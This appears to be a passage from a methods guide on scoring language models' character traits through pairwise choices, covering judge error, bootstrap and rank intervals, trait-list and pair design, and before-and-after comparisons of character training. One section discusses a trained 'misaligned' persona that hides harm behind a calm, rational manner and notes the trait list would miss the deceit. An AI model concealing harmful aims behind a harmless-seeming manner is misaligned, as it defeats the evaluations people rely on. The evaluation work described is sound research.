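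According to the Stanford slides, the usual fitting methods are robust to label noise of about 10%. This is fair for the order of the items, because evenly spread errors never turn a majority into a minority, but not for the size of the gaps, which the errors shrink. Errors also stop the log-odds from adding up as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Suppose a language model's true rates are 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and, as Bradley-Terry predicts, 90% for A over C. If 10% of its choices are recorded wrongly, these rates become 70%, 70% and 82%, but Bradley-Terry predicts 84.5% from two steps of 70%. A language model whose preferences fit one ranking perfectly would therefore seem to depart from it slightly.

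One of Maiya and colleagues' main findings is that trait scores spread out dramatically after character training, which they take to mean that the models became more "opinionated". The scores could also spread out because a trained model expresses its chosen trait more clearly, so the judge makes fewer errors, even if the model's preferences stayed the same.

Uneven errors are more serious because they can change the order. If the judge reads 10% of warm answers as precise but never makes the opposite mistake, two equally preferred traits will appear 35 points apart. A researcher can check for uneven errors by having people label a few hundred answers and comparing their labels with the judge's. If both kinds of error occur at the same rate e, the true preference is (recorded preference − e) / (1 − 2e), and the researcher can build the same correction into the likelihood before fitting.

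### Which method to use

| Method | What the researcher must supply | When it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Elo update | K and an order for the choices | Choices keep arriving and someone needs a current score |
| Bradley-Terry | All the records, and a prior for traits that always win or lose | A finished trait-choice test, especially with randomly drawn pairs |
| Thurstone, equal variances | The same | Wherever Bradley-Terry would do, with almost the same result |
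| Thurstone, separate variances | Many more choices per trait | Some traits seem much more erratic than others |
| Plain win rate | Opponents of similar strength for every trait | A quick ranking, or a check on a fitted one |

When every trait has met every other equally often, the plain win rate gives exactly the same order as Bradley-Terry, because the fit depends only on total wins. With random pairs, some traits face stronger opponents than others, and Bradley-Terry corrects for that. If true scores have a standard deviation of 150 points, a trait's average opponent over 142 random choices will typically be about 13 points stronger or weaker than the average for all traits. The win rate is still easy to interpret when no single ranking fits the choices, because it estimates how often the language model picks the trait over another chosen at random from the list.

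## Uncertainty intervals for trait scores and ranks

A fitted score is an estimate, and running the same test again would give a slightly different one. Its standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains that value in 95% of repeated experiments.

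### The standard error of a score

When the likelihood falls steeply on both sides of its peak, only a narrow range of scores fits the choices well. The information measures this steepness as the curvature of the log-likelihood at the peak. If a trait has probability p of winning a choice, that choice adds p(1 − p) to the information about the trait's score in log-odds, which is 1/4 when the two traits are equally strong.

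Information from independent choices adds up, and the variance of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total. After n choices between near-equal traits, the total is n/4, so

standard error = 2/√n in log-odds, or about 347/√n in Elo points.

| Design | Choices per trait | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | 347 | 19 | ±37 |
| Krishna and colleagues | 142 | 29 | ±57 |
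| Replication on the moehlert blog | 28 | 66 | ±129 |

These figures are for a Bradley-Terry fit. A single pass of Elo updates at K = 32 would leave about 53 points of noise in the scores from the two larger designs.

The formula also treats the opponents' scores as known, although they are estimates too. Their errors largely cancel when a trait is compared with many different opponents. Differences in strength between traits have a slightly larger effect, because lopsided choices carry less information. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 150 points, the standard error for an average trait is about 8% larger than in the table.

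Textbook theory for such formulas assumes a fixed number of unknowns, but each added trait brings another score to estimate. Fang and colleagues trace how statisticians extended the theory to a growing number of scores. A 1999 proof covered tournaments that compare every item with every other, and a 2023 proof extended the result to random designs that never compare most pairs. The trait-choice designs are much denser. About 63% of pairs should have been compared at least once in the data of Krishna and colleagues, and about 91% in a run by Maiya and colleagues.

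### Why the extremes are less certain

If a language model nearly always rejects a trait, one more rejection reveals little about whether the true rate is 97% or 99%. The information per choice shrinks accordingly, as this table shows for a trait that meets only average opponents:

| Win rate (or loss rate) | Information per choice | Standard error after 347 choices | After 142 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
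| 50% | 0.25 | 19 | 29 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 22 | 34 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 31 | 49 |
| 97% | 0.03 | 55 | 85 |

The error is also lopsided for traits with extreme scores. For example, a trait that wins 3 of its 142 choices against average opponents scores 666 points below the average if the model has no prior. The standard error is 101, so the usual interval runs from 865 to 468 points below the average.

A more accurate method is to keep every score whose likelihood is at least 15% of the maximum, which gives a 95% interval from 909 to 498 points below. The interval extends further down than up because getting only three wins is stronger evidence against a moderately low score than against a very low one.

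### The bootstrap and what to resample

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by imitating a repeat of the experiment. For a test with 25,000 trait choices, the procedure is:

1. Draw 25,000 records at random from the original 25,000, returning each one before the next draw. Some records will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the drawn records, with the same prior as before.
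3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times and save each trait's score from every fit.
4. For each trait, sort the 1,000 scores and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

ValueArena (2026) uses this procedure on its judgments of language models and publishes the average of the refitted scores instead of the score from the original data. The prior in the second step keeps the scores of rarely chosen traits finite. If a trait has three wins, a resample has about a 5% chance of including none of them, and without the prior the trait's score would then be minus infinity.

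The researcher should resample whatever a repeat of the experiment would draw afresh. If each trial has its own user message, the researcher should resample single records. If several trials share a message, the researcher should resample messages and keep each message's trials together. For example, a request for a limerick may favour "playful" over many opponents, and a repeat of the experiment might not include that request.

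Treating such records as independent makes the intervals too narrow. If m records share a source and any two of them have correlation r, they carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent records. Suppose a researcher draws only 2,500 combinations of trait pair and message and collects ten answers to each. The file has 25,000 rows, and a bootstrap on single rows would give an average trait a standard error of about 19 points. If the ten answers have a correlation of 0.5, the correct figure is 44. If they always agree, it is 59.

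Reusing a few messages for many different pairs does less damage, but it limits the benefit of collecting more choices. With 25,000 choices spread over 20 messages, each trait has about 17 choices per message. A correlation of only 0.05 between those 17 choices raises the standard error from 19 points to 25. At that correlation, no number of choices collected with the same 20 messages can give more precision than 400 independent choices per trait. Resampling only 20 messages also gives an unreliable estimate of this effect, so using more messages is the better remedy.

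If Maiya and colleagues drew from the whole WildChat collection, few messages came up twice, and resampling single choices is reasonable.

The problem is more serious in related tests. Chang and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals from 24,000 judgments on only 1,000 scenarios. Many of these judgments came from the same judge comparing the same two answers on different criteria. ValueArena resamples single judgments, which makes the intervals too narrow when there are few scenarios, according to its methods page.

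Dilemma tests, such as those in *Mind the Gap*, create dependent records in another way, because one choice of action counts for or against several values. If two values support the chosen action and three support the other, pairing each winner with each loser turns one decision into six results. Resampling should therefore draw whole dilemmas rather than the individual results.

### Robust standard errors

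The formula 347/√n relies on the Bradley-Terry model being right, because it takes the randomness of each choice from the model's own prediction. A robust standard error uses the observed deviations from those predictions instead. For one trait, with its opponents' scores held fixed, the robust variance in log-odds is

[sum of (S − E)²] / [sum of E(1 − E)]²

where S is the result of each choice and E the predicted chance of winning it. If the model is right, (S − E)² equals E(1 − E) on average, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

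Suppose a trait wins 70 of 100 choices against weak opponents and 70 of 100 against strong ones. The fitted scores predict 90 wins in the first group and 50 in the second. Predicted and actual wins both total 140, so changing the trait's score would not improve the fit, even though both predictions are wrong.

The ordinary calculation gives total information of 100 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.25 = 34 and a standard error of 1/√34, or 30 points. The observed squared deviations add up to 50 instead of 34. The robust standard error is therefore √50/34, or 36 points, about a fifth larger.

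The version for all traits at once is called the "sandwich" estimator because its formula places a matrix of observed deviations between two copies of the inverse information matrix. It can also allow for shared messages if the researcher sums the deviations S − E within each message before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction add up. A bootstrap that resamples messages gives similar protection, since it measures the variation in scores without using the model's formula for it.

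Neither method corrects a poor fit. In the example, the language model picks the trait 70% of the time against both weak and strong opponents, a pattern no single score can reproduce. The robust interval is for the score that best fits this mix of opponents, and a different mix would give a different score even with unlimited data.

### Why ranks are less certain than scores

A trait's rank is one plus the number of traits with higher scores, so it depends on every trait's score. When many traits have similar scores, a small error in one trait's score can move it many places in the ranking.

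If the true scores of 144 traits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 150 points, neighbouring traits in the middle of the list are about 2.6 points apart, so an error of 29 points moves a trait about 11 places. Around 300 points above the average, neighbours are about 19 points apart, so a larger error of 40 points moves a trait only about two places.

This affects how to read one of the main findings of Krishna and colleagues, who calculated how much each trait's rank varied across nine language models. The standard deviation was 9.2 places for traits near the top of the list, 15.7 near the bottom and 22.5 for ranks 51 to 100. They concluded that models develop distinct personalities in this middle tier.

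Sampling noise also makes ranks vary most in the middle. With a spread of 150 points and a Bradley-Terry fit, noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 places, compared with the 22.5 found. Because variances add, the real differences between models would have a standard deviation of about 20 places, and most of the finding would hold. If the scores came from a single pass of Elo updates at K = 32, the standard deviation would be about 19 places from noise and only about 12 from real differences. A wider spread of scores would reduce the noise in ranks in both cases.

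The middle 95% of a trait's ranks across bootstrap fits is an unreliable interval for its true rank when traits have equal or nearly equal scores, as *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows. With exact ties, the chance that the interval contains the true rank falls towards zero as the number of traits grows.

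This happens because resampling adds new noise to scores that already contain noise. Suppose a language model has almost no preferences, and "precise" truly ranks first of 144 traits, but by a tiny margin. Its estimated rank then depends mostly on luck and will usually be somewhere in the middle. The bootstrap treats the estimated scores as the truth, so to come first in a resample, "precise" would have to overtake every trait that finished above it by chance. By a rough calculation, its interval would include first place in fewer than one experiment in ten.

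*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found the same weakness in simulated leaderboards. Bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals based on pairwise tests, corrected for the number of tests, contained the true rank 98% of the time even with ties.

### Rank intervals that hold for all traits together

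Mogstad and colleagues avoid the problem by putting intervals on the differences between scores and deriving the ranks from those. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe free software for the R programming language that does the calculation:

1. Fit the scores and estimate their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each score's error and shows how the errors in different scores vary together.
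2. Calculate the difference between every two traits' scores, with its standard error.
3. Simulate several thousand sets of errors from a normal distribution with that covariance matrix. In each set, find the pair whose errors differ most, measured in standard errors of that pair's difference. The critical value, c, is the number that these largest differences stay below 95% of the time.
4. Count one trait as clearly above another if their scores differ by more than c standard errors.
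5. A trait's best possible rank is one plus the number of traits clearly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of traits minus the number clearly below it.

In at least 95% of experiments, every verdict in the fourth step is correct, so all the rank intervals are correct too. The errors must be approximately normal, but they may be unequal and correlated, so the covariance matrix can come from a robust formula or a bootstrap over messages.

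Suppose a test has five traits, with a standard error of 41 points for each difference. The critical value for five equally uncertain traits is 2.73, so two scores have to differ by more than 112 points to be significantly different.

| Trait | Score | Clearly above it | Clearly below it | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| precise | 1,180 | none | warm, formal, playful, poetic | 1 |
| warm | 1,050 | precise | playful, poetic | 2–3 |
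| formal | 1,010 | precise | poetic | 2–4 |
| playful | 930 | precise, warm | none | 3–5 |
| poetic | 830 | precise, warm, formal | none | 4–5 |

The first place of "precise" is secure, but "formal" could be anywhere from second to fourth.

For 144 traits, the critical value rises to about 4.45, because any of the 10,296 pairs could show a misleading difference. A researcher who used the ordinary 1.96 for every pair would find about 515 seemingly clear differences in a model with no preferences. If the researcher wants the rank of only one trait, chosen before seeing the results, about 3.4 is enough, because only that trait's 143 comparisons count.

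The effect on the trait lists is severe. The following intervals are approximate and again assume that the true scores have a standard deviation of 150 points:

| Trait's position | Interval with 10,256 choices | Interval with 25,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| At the average score, about 72nd | 13–132 | 29–116 |
| 300 points above average, about 4th | 1–46 | 1–23 |

One run of either design can show that a trait belongs near the top or the bottom, but exact places in the middle mean almost nothing. Csranks can narrow the intervals somewhat by working in steps. At each step it sets aside the pairs it has already separated and calculates a smaller critical value for the rest.

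Readers often care only about the top few traits, and csranks can list every trait that might belong to, say, the top five. Such a list usually contains more than five traits, and with 144 traits and 10,256 choices it could include dozens.

Longer lists make ranks more uncertain. Mogstad and colleagues ranked areas of the United States by how well children from poor families do as adults. Their intervals were narrow for the 50 most populous areas but much less informative when the ranking included every area. Smaller areas have noisier estimates, and each added area may fall close to others in the ranking. Shortening a trait list in advance helps because the remaining traits have fewer close neighbours and each appears in more comparisons for the same total number of choices.

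Researchers have begun to apply these methods to rankings of language models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the rank sets of Mogstad and colleagues for scores that may change with the prompt. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) builds similar sets for Bradley-Terry scores and certifies that a model is in the top k only if the worst rank in its set is k or better. The same calculation works for ranking traits.

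A simpler method compares the scores' intervals. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) summarises a version by Gao and colleagues (2023) for Bradley-Terry scores. This version gives the item of interest a 95% interval and all other items slightly wider ones, then counts the intervals that lie entirely above or below that item's interval. This needs less calculation, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is clear. In simulations by Mogstad and colleagues, another method based on score intervals generally gave much wider rank intervals than their own method.

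### What the intervals leave out

All these intervals describe how much the results would vary if someone repeated the test with the same instructions, judge and traits. Changing any of those three could move a score by more than its standard error, and collecting more choices under the same conditions would not reveal that shift.

The instructions are the easiest to vary, and Maiya and colleagues used three wordings. Suppose a trait scores 1,010, 1,080 and 1,150 under these wordings, each with a standard error of 19. The standard deviation between wordings is 70 points, so changing the wording affects the score far more than sampling noise does. Treating the three as a random sample of possible wordings gives an average of 1,080, with a 95% interval of about ±174 points. Three wordings are enough to show that a score is sensitive to the instructions, but too few to predict the score under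 a new wording.

For models tested on many tasks, Neuhof and Benjamini developed an interval that should contain a model's rank on a new task drawn from the same source. They calculate a rank interval for each task, then take a low value among the lower limits and a high value among the upper limits. If wordings replace tasks, three wordings can support a guarantee of at most 50% coverage, even before allowing for errors in the separate intervals. A 95% guarantee would require at least 39 wordings, and the researcher would have to draw them at random from a defined population instead of writing a few by hand.

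Judge errors are harder to detect because they can be the same in every record. If the judge tends to read warm answers as precise, the bootstrap repeats that error in every resample, so the interval narrows around the wrong value as the data grow. Maiya and colleagues say that repeating the test with other judges and consulting human raters would strengthen their findings. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that judge bias may have affected their conclusions. Several judges can still share a bias, and ValueArena warns that systematic agreement among its judges shows up as "truth".

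The trait list affects ranks even when the language model and the judge stay the same. If the language model usually chooses "methodical" over other traits, adding five near-synonyms of it to the list would push most other traits down five places. It would also lower their scores slightly, because the average score stays at 1,000. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gaps between the original traits' scores would not change, so a gap and its interval are more likely than a rank to apply to another list.

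## Choosing the traits, the pairs and the number of choices

Adding near-synonyms to the trait list leaves the gaps between the other traits' scores unchanged only if the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, which traits are on the list can change the order of the traits as well as their scores.

### How the trait list shapes the scores

Suppose a list has only three traits. A language model chooses "structured" over "playful" 75% of the time, "structured" over "warm" 60% of the time, and "playful" over "warm" 60% of the time. The researcher then adds ten near-synonyms of "structured", such as "systematic" and "methodical", and the language model treats each of them exactly like the original word. If every pair meets equally often, the fitted scores change as follows:

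| Trait | Win rate, 3 traits | Score, 3 traits | Win rate, 13 traits | Score, 13 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| structured | 67.5% | 1,085 | 52.9% | 1,020 |
| playful | 42.5% | 964 | 27.9% | 847 |
| warm | 40.0% | 952 | 40.0% | 935 |

"Playful" drops from 12 points above "warm" to nearly 90 points below it, because eleven of its twelve opponents are now words it does badly against. The language model still chooses "playful" over "warm" 60% of the time.

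Researchers who study voting call such copies clones, and *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists sensitivity to clones among Elo's well-known drawbacks. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a small game in which adding a copy of the weakest player raised another player's Elo rating from 0.56 to 0.66, on a scale from 0 for the weakest player to 1 for the strongest.

The same problem arises when developers train language models on people's choices between answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the usual Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large scores is not robust to near-copies. Their remedy gives each item less weight the more it resembles others. In the example above, giving each of the eleven "structured" words a weight of 1/11 restores the original gaps exactly. For a trait list, the researcher has to decide which words count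 as near-copies and has no neutral way to do so.

The 144-trait list has several such clusters. "Structured", "systematic", "methodical", "disciplined", "logical", "rational" and "analytical" are close in meaning, as are "academic", "scholarly" and "intellectual". The seven words in the first cluster form 21 pairs, so about 51 of 25,000 random trials would compare two of them. In those trials the judge has to tell, for example, a systematic answer from a methodical one, and its verdict may be close to random.

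Overlapping traits mainly affect how readers interpret the results. Krishna and colleagues found that all the models they tested converged on a systematic, methodical and analytical manner. This is probably one shared tendency that appears three times because the list includes three similar traits.

A few near-synonyms are still worth keeping, to check whether wording affects the scores. With 142 choices per trait, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 41 points, so if "systematic" and "methodical" finish 150 points apart, the language model or the judge is probably reacting to the word itself as well as its meaning.

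Including opposites such as "formal" and "casual" can show what a language model avoids as well as what it favours, and the judge can usually tell them apart. But a random design compares them directly only two or three times in 25,000 trials, so a researcher interested in that contrast should schedule the pair deliberately.

### Checking the list against a specification

Developers often have a written specification of the character they want. Before collecting data, the researcher should check that the trait list includes an adjective for each trait in the specification and one for its opposite. Maiya and colleagues cite Anthropic's stated wish for "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness", but of the three matching adjectives, their list includes only "curious".

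The list also lacks the names of four of their own eleven personas. The table shows these four and two of the others:

| Persona | Name on the list? | Nearest words on the list | Opposites on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | yes | deferential | unapologetic |
| Sarcastic | yes | irreverent, humorous | serious, but not "sincere" |
| Nonchalant | no | casual, calm, leisurely | anxious, urgent |
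| Mathematical | no | logical, precise, analytical | intuitive, approximate |
| Flourishing (candid and devoted to humanity's good) | no | ethical, direct, blunt | indirect, sycophantic |
| Misaligned (secretly harmful) | no | none that implies deceit | ethical, protective |

The gap matters most for the misaligned persona. Its constitution, the list of first-person statements used to train it, describes harm hidden behind a manner that seems "calm, rational, and conversationally coherent". The trait list includes "calm" and "rational" but not "malicious", "deceptive" or "manipulative". A model that learned the persona perfectly could therefore gain points for traits that sound harmless. The misaligned version of Llama 3.1 8B became more argumentative and less remorseful, so the test detected a change, though not the deceit itself.

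A trait word missing from the list isn't always worth adding. "Honest" is also missing, but honesty rarely shows in an answer such as a packing list, and the judge may pick whichever other trait is visible. To test a new word in a short pilot, the researcher tells a language model to answer in the manner the word describes, then asks the judge to choose between that word and a random one. If the judge seldom picks the right word, the trait's score will mostly measure how visible the trait is.

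Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, built opposites into the pool. Ten experts at a half-day workshop drew up 48 principles for AI systems in teaching, and a panel of 23 then rated their importance. For each principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that follows it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. This gave 144 scenarios, as many as there are traits on Maiya and colleagues' list. Every principle has nominally equal weight in that pool, whereas the trait list has seven words for some ideas and one for others.

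### Which pairs to compare

| Scheme | Rule | What it saves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Draw two traits at random for each trial | Planning, since the researcher can stop or add trials at any point | Some pairs never meet, and some traits face stronger opponents |
| Round robin | Compare every pair equally often | Any correction for unequal opponents | The cost grows with the square of the list's length |
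| Balanced incomplete design | Give every trait the same number of choices, against a planned subset of opponents | Trials, which can go to repeating the planned pairs | The Bradley-Terry model has to fill in all the other pairs |
| Adaptive design | Use the results so far to pick the next pair | Trials whose result is almost certain | The selection rule can affect the scores |

When pairs are drawn at random, about 900 of the 10,296 pairs (9%) have still not come up after 25,000 draws. About 3,800 have not come up after 10,256 draws, the number of trials Krishna and colleagues ran on each model. With only 40 more trials per model, they could have compared every pair once.

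In December 2025, Autenrieth ran a round robin on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, asking the model which scenario it preferred in all 10,296 possible pairs. Each pair was presented ten times, for 102,960 calls. These calls take little compute because the reply is a single letter. A trait choice takes more because the model has to write a full answer to a user, which the judge then has to assess.

Some of those calls probably added little information. In 2,304 of the pairs, or 22%, one scenario follows a principle and the other contradicts the same principle or a different one. If GPT-5.1 nearly always chose the scenario that follows a principle, ten repeats were hardly more useful than one or two would have been. For closer pairs, ten repeats are enough to estimate the win probability only to within about 31 percentage points either way.

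A researcher could use a balanced incomplete design, pairing each of 144 traits with only 40 of the others, chosen at random. That leaves 2,880 pairs, and 25,000 trials would cover each of them eight or nine times. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the standard errors are only about 1% larger than in a full round robin, or about 6% larger if each trait is paired with only ten others.

The choice of opponents matters more than their number. Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking needs a connected design, in which a chain of comparisons links any two traits. But a connected design can still give imprecise estimates. Suppose the traits form a single chain, with each compared only to its neighbours. With 25,000 trials, the gap between any two neighbours has a standard error of about 26 points, but the errors accumulate along the chain. The gap between the two end traits has a standard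 error of about 314 points, compared with 26 in a round robin of the same size.

**Adaptive designs.** Choices between evenly matched items carry the most information. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this principle to measure language models' preferences among 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak". These outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about cheaply. Their procedure works as follows:

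1. Compare each outcome with the same small number of others, chosen at random, and fit a first set of scores.
2. List the pairs not yet compared. Keep those that have both a small gap in score and few comparisons so far, loosening the limits if too few pairs qualify.
3. Compare a random batch of these pairs, refit the scores and repeat.

Mazeika and colleagues report that this gave more accurate results than random pairs for the same number of queries. The possible gain depends on how widely the scores are spread. If 144 traits have true scores with a standard deviation of 150 points, a random pair gives on average 77% as much information as an evenly matched pair. Using only evenly matched pairs could then save at most about a quarter of the choices. With a standard deviation of 300 points, it could save nearly half.

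ASAP, another adaptive method, comes from *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020). It keeps a probability distribution for every item's score and selects the pairs expected to yield the most information. *GitRanking* (2022) used ASAP to reduce the work for people ranking software topics. *Just Sort It!* (2015) uses an ordinary sorting algorithm to choose the comparisons, which tends to pair similar items. In its tests, all the adaptive strategies beat random sampling, but most were difficult to run and needed a lot of computation.

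Adaptive methods are most useful for narrow questions, such as which five traits rank highest. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) shows that the number of comparisons an item then needs grows with the inverse square of its distance from the cut-off. A trait whose average win rate is 20 percentage points from the cut-off needs about a hundredth as many comparisons as a trait 2 points away.

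The practical gains can be much smaller. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared this kind of active ranking with simply counting wins, using 8 to 256 comparisons. It treated the results of 4,096 comparisons as the truth. The two methods were almost equally accurate, and only simple counting could run all its comparisons in parallel.

A more serious objection is that if the log-odds don't add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires, the final scores depend on how often each pair is compared. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove this in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, and the three traits at the start illustrate it. If "structured" is compared with both of the others but they are never compared with each other, "warm" finishes 120 points above "playful". If "playful" is compared with both of the others but "structured" is never compared with "warm", "playful"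 finishes 70 points above "warm". Both designs are connected, and the language model's preferences are the same in each.

An adaptive rule uses earlier results to decide how often to present each pair, so two language models can end up with different sets of pairs. Part of the difference between their profiles may then come from the selection rule. For 144 traits, a round robin is practical and avoids this problem.

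### How many choices to collect

The number of choices depends on whether the researcher wants accurate scores or accurate win probabilities for particular pairs. For scores, the formula 347/√n gives the number of choices per trait, and each choice counts for two traits:

| Target standard error (points) | Choices per trait | Total for 144 traits | Total for 20 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,207 | 87,000 | 12,100 |
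| 20 | 302 | 21,700 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 134 | 9,700 | 1,300 |

These totals are for traits of similar strength. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 150 points, an average trait needs about a sixth more choices. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many choices.

Detecting cycles is far more expensive because it requires repeats of the same pair. A trait's score draws on its choices against every opponent, but whether "playful" really beats "precise" in a cycle depends on the choices between those two. Suppose the true preference is 2/3, a lead of 120 points. The number of choices needed to tell it from an even split, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is

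n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.471) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

where 0.5 and 0.471 are the standard deviations of a single choice at even odds and at 2/3. For all 10,296 pairs, that comes to about 700,000 choices. For 20 traits, which form only 190 pairs, it is about 12,900.

Even 68 choices per pair can easily miss a cycle. If all three preferences in the cycle are 2/3, each test has an 80% chance of detecting its preference, so the chance of detecting all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. Raising that 51% to 80% takes about 100 choices per pair, or 19,000 in total for 20 traits.

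### A two-stage design

A sensible compromise is to measure the whole list roughly and a short list closely.

**Stage one** is a round robin of all 144 traits, with every pair compared once in each order. This takes 20,592 choices, fewer than Maiya and colleagues collected for each wording of their prompt. Each trait appears in 286 choices, which gives a standard error of about 21 points.

**Stage two** is a round robin of about 20 traits with 68 choices per pair, or 12,920 choices in total. If the choices are independent, this reduces the standard error of each trait's score to about 10 points.

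The two stages together take about 33,500 choices, less than 5% of the number needed to test every pair on the full list.

Before stage one, the researcher should choose the specification's main traits and their opposites for the short list. The researcher can then add traits that did unexpectedly well or badly against particular opponents, but should use only one word from each cluster of near-synonyms. If the aim is to estimate how common cycles are on the full list, the short list has to be a random sample, because cycles may be more or less common in a hand-picked one.

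The tests for cycles should use only the new choices. With one choice per pair, a language model with no preferences would produce an apparent cycle in about a quarter of the 487,344 possible groups of three traits. If a researcher picks the most striking of these and tests them on the same data, chance results will look like real cycles.

### Balancing the order of the traits

A language model may favour Choice 1 or Choice 2 whatever traits they name. In an experiment reported in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, researchers copied Gemma 3 27B's internal activations from the end of one prompt into another that offered two unrelated tasks. In about 31% of cases, this switched the choice to the position favoured in the first prompt. This suggests that the model had stored its choice partly as a position, though it doesn't prove a general bias towards either position.

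An unbalanced order can create patterns even when a language model has no preferences among the traits. Suppose the model picks the first choice 70% of the time, whatever the traits are. If the prompts list traits alphabetically, "abstract" and "academic" will be near the top of the ranking. If "precise" always comes before "warm", "warm" before "playful" and "playful" before "precise", the three traits will form a cycle, with each beating the next about 70% of the time.

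Comparing each pair equally often in both orders prevents a model's preference for the first or second option from favoring either trait. Autenrieth ran five of the ten repeats in each order, and Mazeika and colleagues also swapped the options and combined the results. If a model picks Choice 1 every time, the combined result is an even split, which both studies treat as indifference.

Balancing the order still understates a real preference. Suppose the language model would choose "precise" over "warm" 75% of the time without any position bias, a lead of 191 points. With the bias described above, it chooses "precise" 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 56% when it comes second. The average is about 72%, a lead of 163 points. A researcher who records the order of each trial can recover the full 191 points by including the position term described earlier.

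### Crossing the messages with the pairs

Crossing means using the same set of user messages for every pair. It suits stage two, where the researcher can draw 68 messages at random and use each one once with each of the 190 pairs. For each pair, the traits should appear in one order for half of the messages and in the other order for the rest.

Each message then has its own complete round robin, so the researcher can check whether the rankings differ between coding questions and requests for poems. Differences between pairs also can't come from one pair getting more requests for poems than another.

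The drawback is less variety in the messages. Each trait has 19 choices per message, and if those choices have a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of the trait's score rises from about 10 points to 13. Using 34 messages in both orders instead would raise it to 16. Stage one doesn't require crossing, so it can use a new message for every trial.

If pairing every message with every pair of traits would take too many trials, the researcher can use only some of the traits with each message. For example, with 13 traits and 13 messages, the researcher can assign four traits to each message and test the six pairs among them, choosing the sets so that each of the 78 possible pairs comes up exactly once. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. Each trait appears with four messages and in three trials per message, so a message that favours a trait can do so in at most three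 trials.

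## Comparing two trait profiles

Any difference between two trait profiles contains the sampling errors of both, so it is less certain than either profile alone.

### How character training changed the profiles

Maiya and colleagues scored the traits before and after training each of their 11 personas into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. For the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas, they charted the five traits that rose most and the five that fell most. Traits that matched the persona rose and their opposites fell. For example, the flourishing and loving personas both made the model less arrogant, but the flourishing persona moved it further towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving persona made it gentler and more contemplative.

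The constitutions describe only wanted behaviour, so Maiya and colleagues took the fall in opposed traits as a sign that the models had learned the spirit of the text as well as its letter. Some of that fall occurs because the average score stays at 1,000, so when some traits rise, others have to drop. Suppose training raises 20 traits by 200 points relative to the other 124 and leaves the choices among those 124 alone. Each of the 124 then loses 28 points. An even loss would not push "arrogant" down further than the rest of the 124 in a loving model, so which traits fell furthest is better evidence for their reading than the fall itself.

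The three models also became more alike after training on the loving persona. Before training, Qwen leaned towards "methodical" and "formal", Llama towards "colloquial", and Gemma towards "excitable" and "enthusiastic". With the "most like to adopt" wording, Gemma's top trait before training was "anxious". After training, the average rank correlation between the three profiles rose from 0.44 to 0.87, and the scores of all three models covered a much wider range.

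*Side Effects of Character Training* provides an outside check on the Qwen results. It scores each of the 11 trained versions of Qwen that Maiya and colleagues released against all 11 constitutions, using the EigenBench method of Chang and colleagues. The judges include Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On their own constitutions, the trained versions scored an average of 156 points above the original Qwen, with gains ranging from 15 points for goodness (the flourishing persona under another name) to 241 for sycophancy. GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote the training examples and judged the trait choices, was not among the named reference judges, so its bias as a judge probably doesn't explain these gains.

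The study also found unintended changes. The sarcastic version scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 points of the version trained to be misaligned. Every version except the one trained on goodness scored below the original on goodness. The paper's explanation is that Qwen's earlier training had already made it about as good as it could be, so further training was likely to make it worse. Chance may also have contributed, because every goodness figure subtracts the original model's score, and if that score came out too high, all the trained versions would look worse by comparison.

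### When a change in one trait is real

When two runs are independent, the variances of their scores add, so with equal sample sizes the standard error of a change is √2 times that of a single score. With 347 choices per trait in each run, this is √2 × 18.6, or about 26 points. If the researcher chose a single trait in advance, its score must change by more than about 52 points for the change to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

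A researcher who looks through all 144 changes and reports the largest needs a stricter threshold. To keep the risk of any false alarm among them at 5%, the threshold must rise from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.57.

| Scoring and choices per trait in each run | Standard error of a change (points) | Threshold, one trait named in advance | Threshold, any of 144 traits | Typical largest rise by chance |
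|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 347 | 26 | 52 | 94 | 69 |
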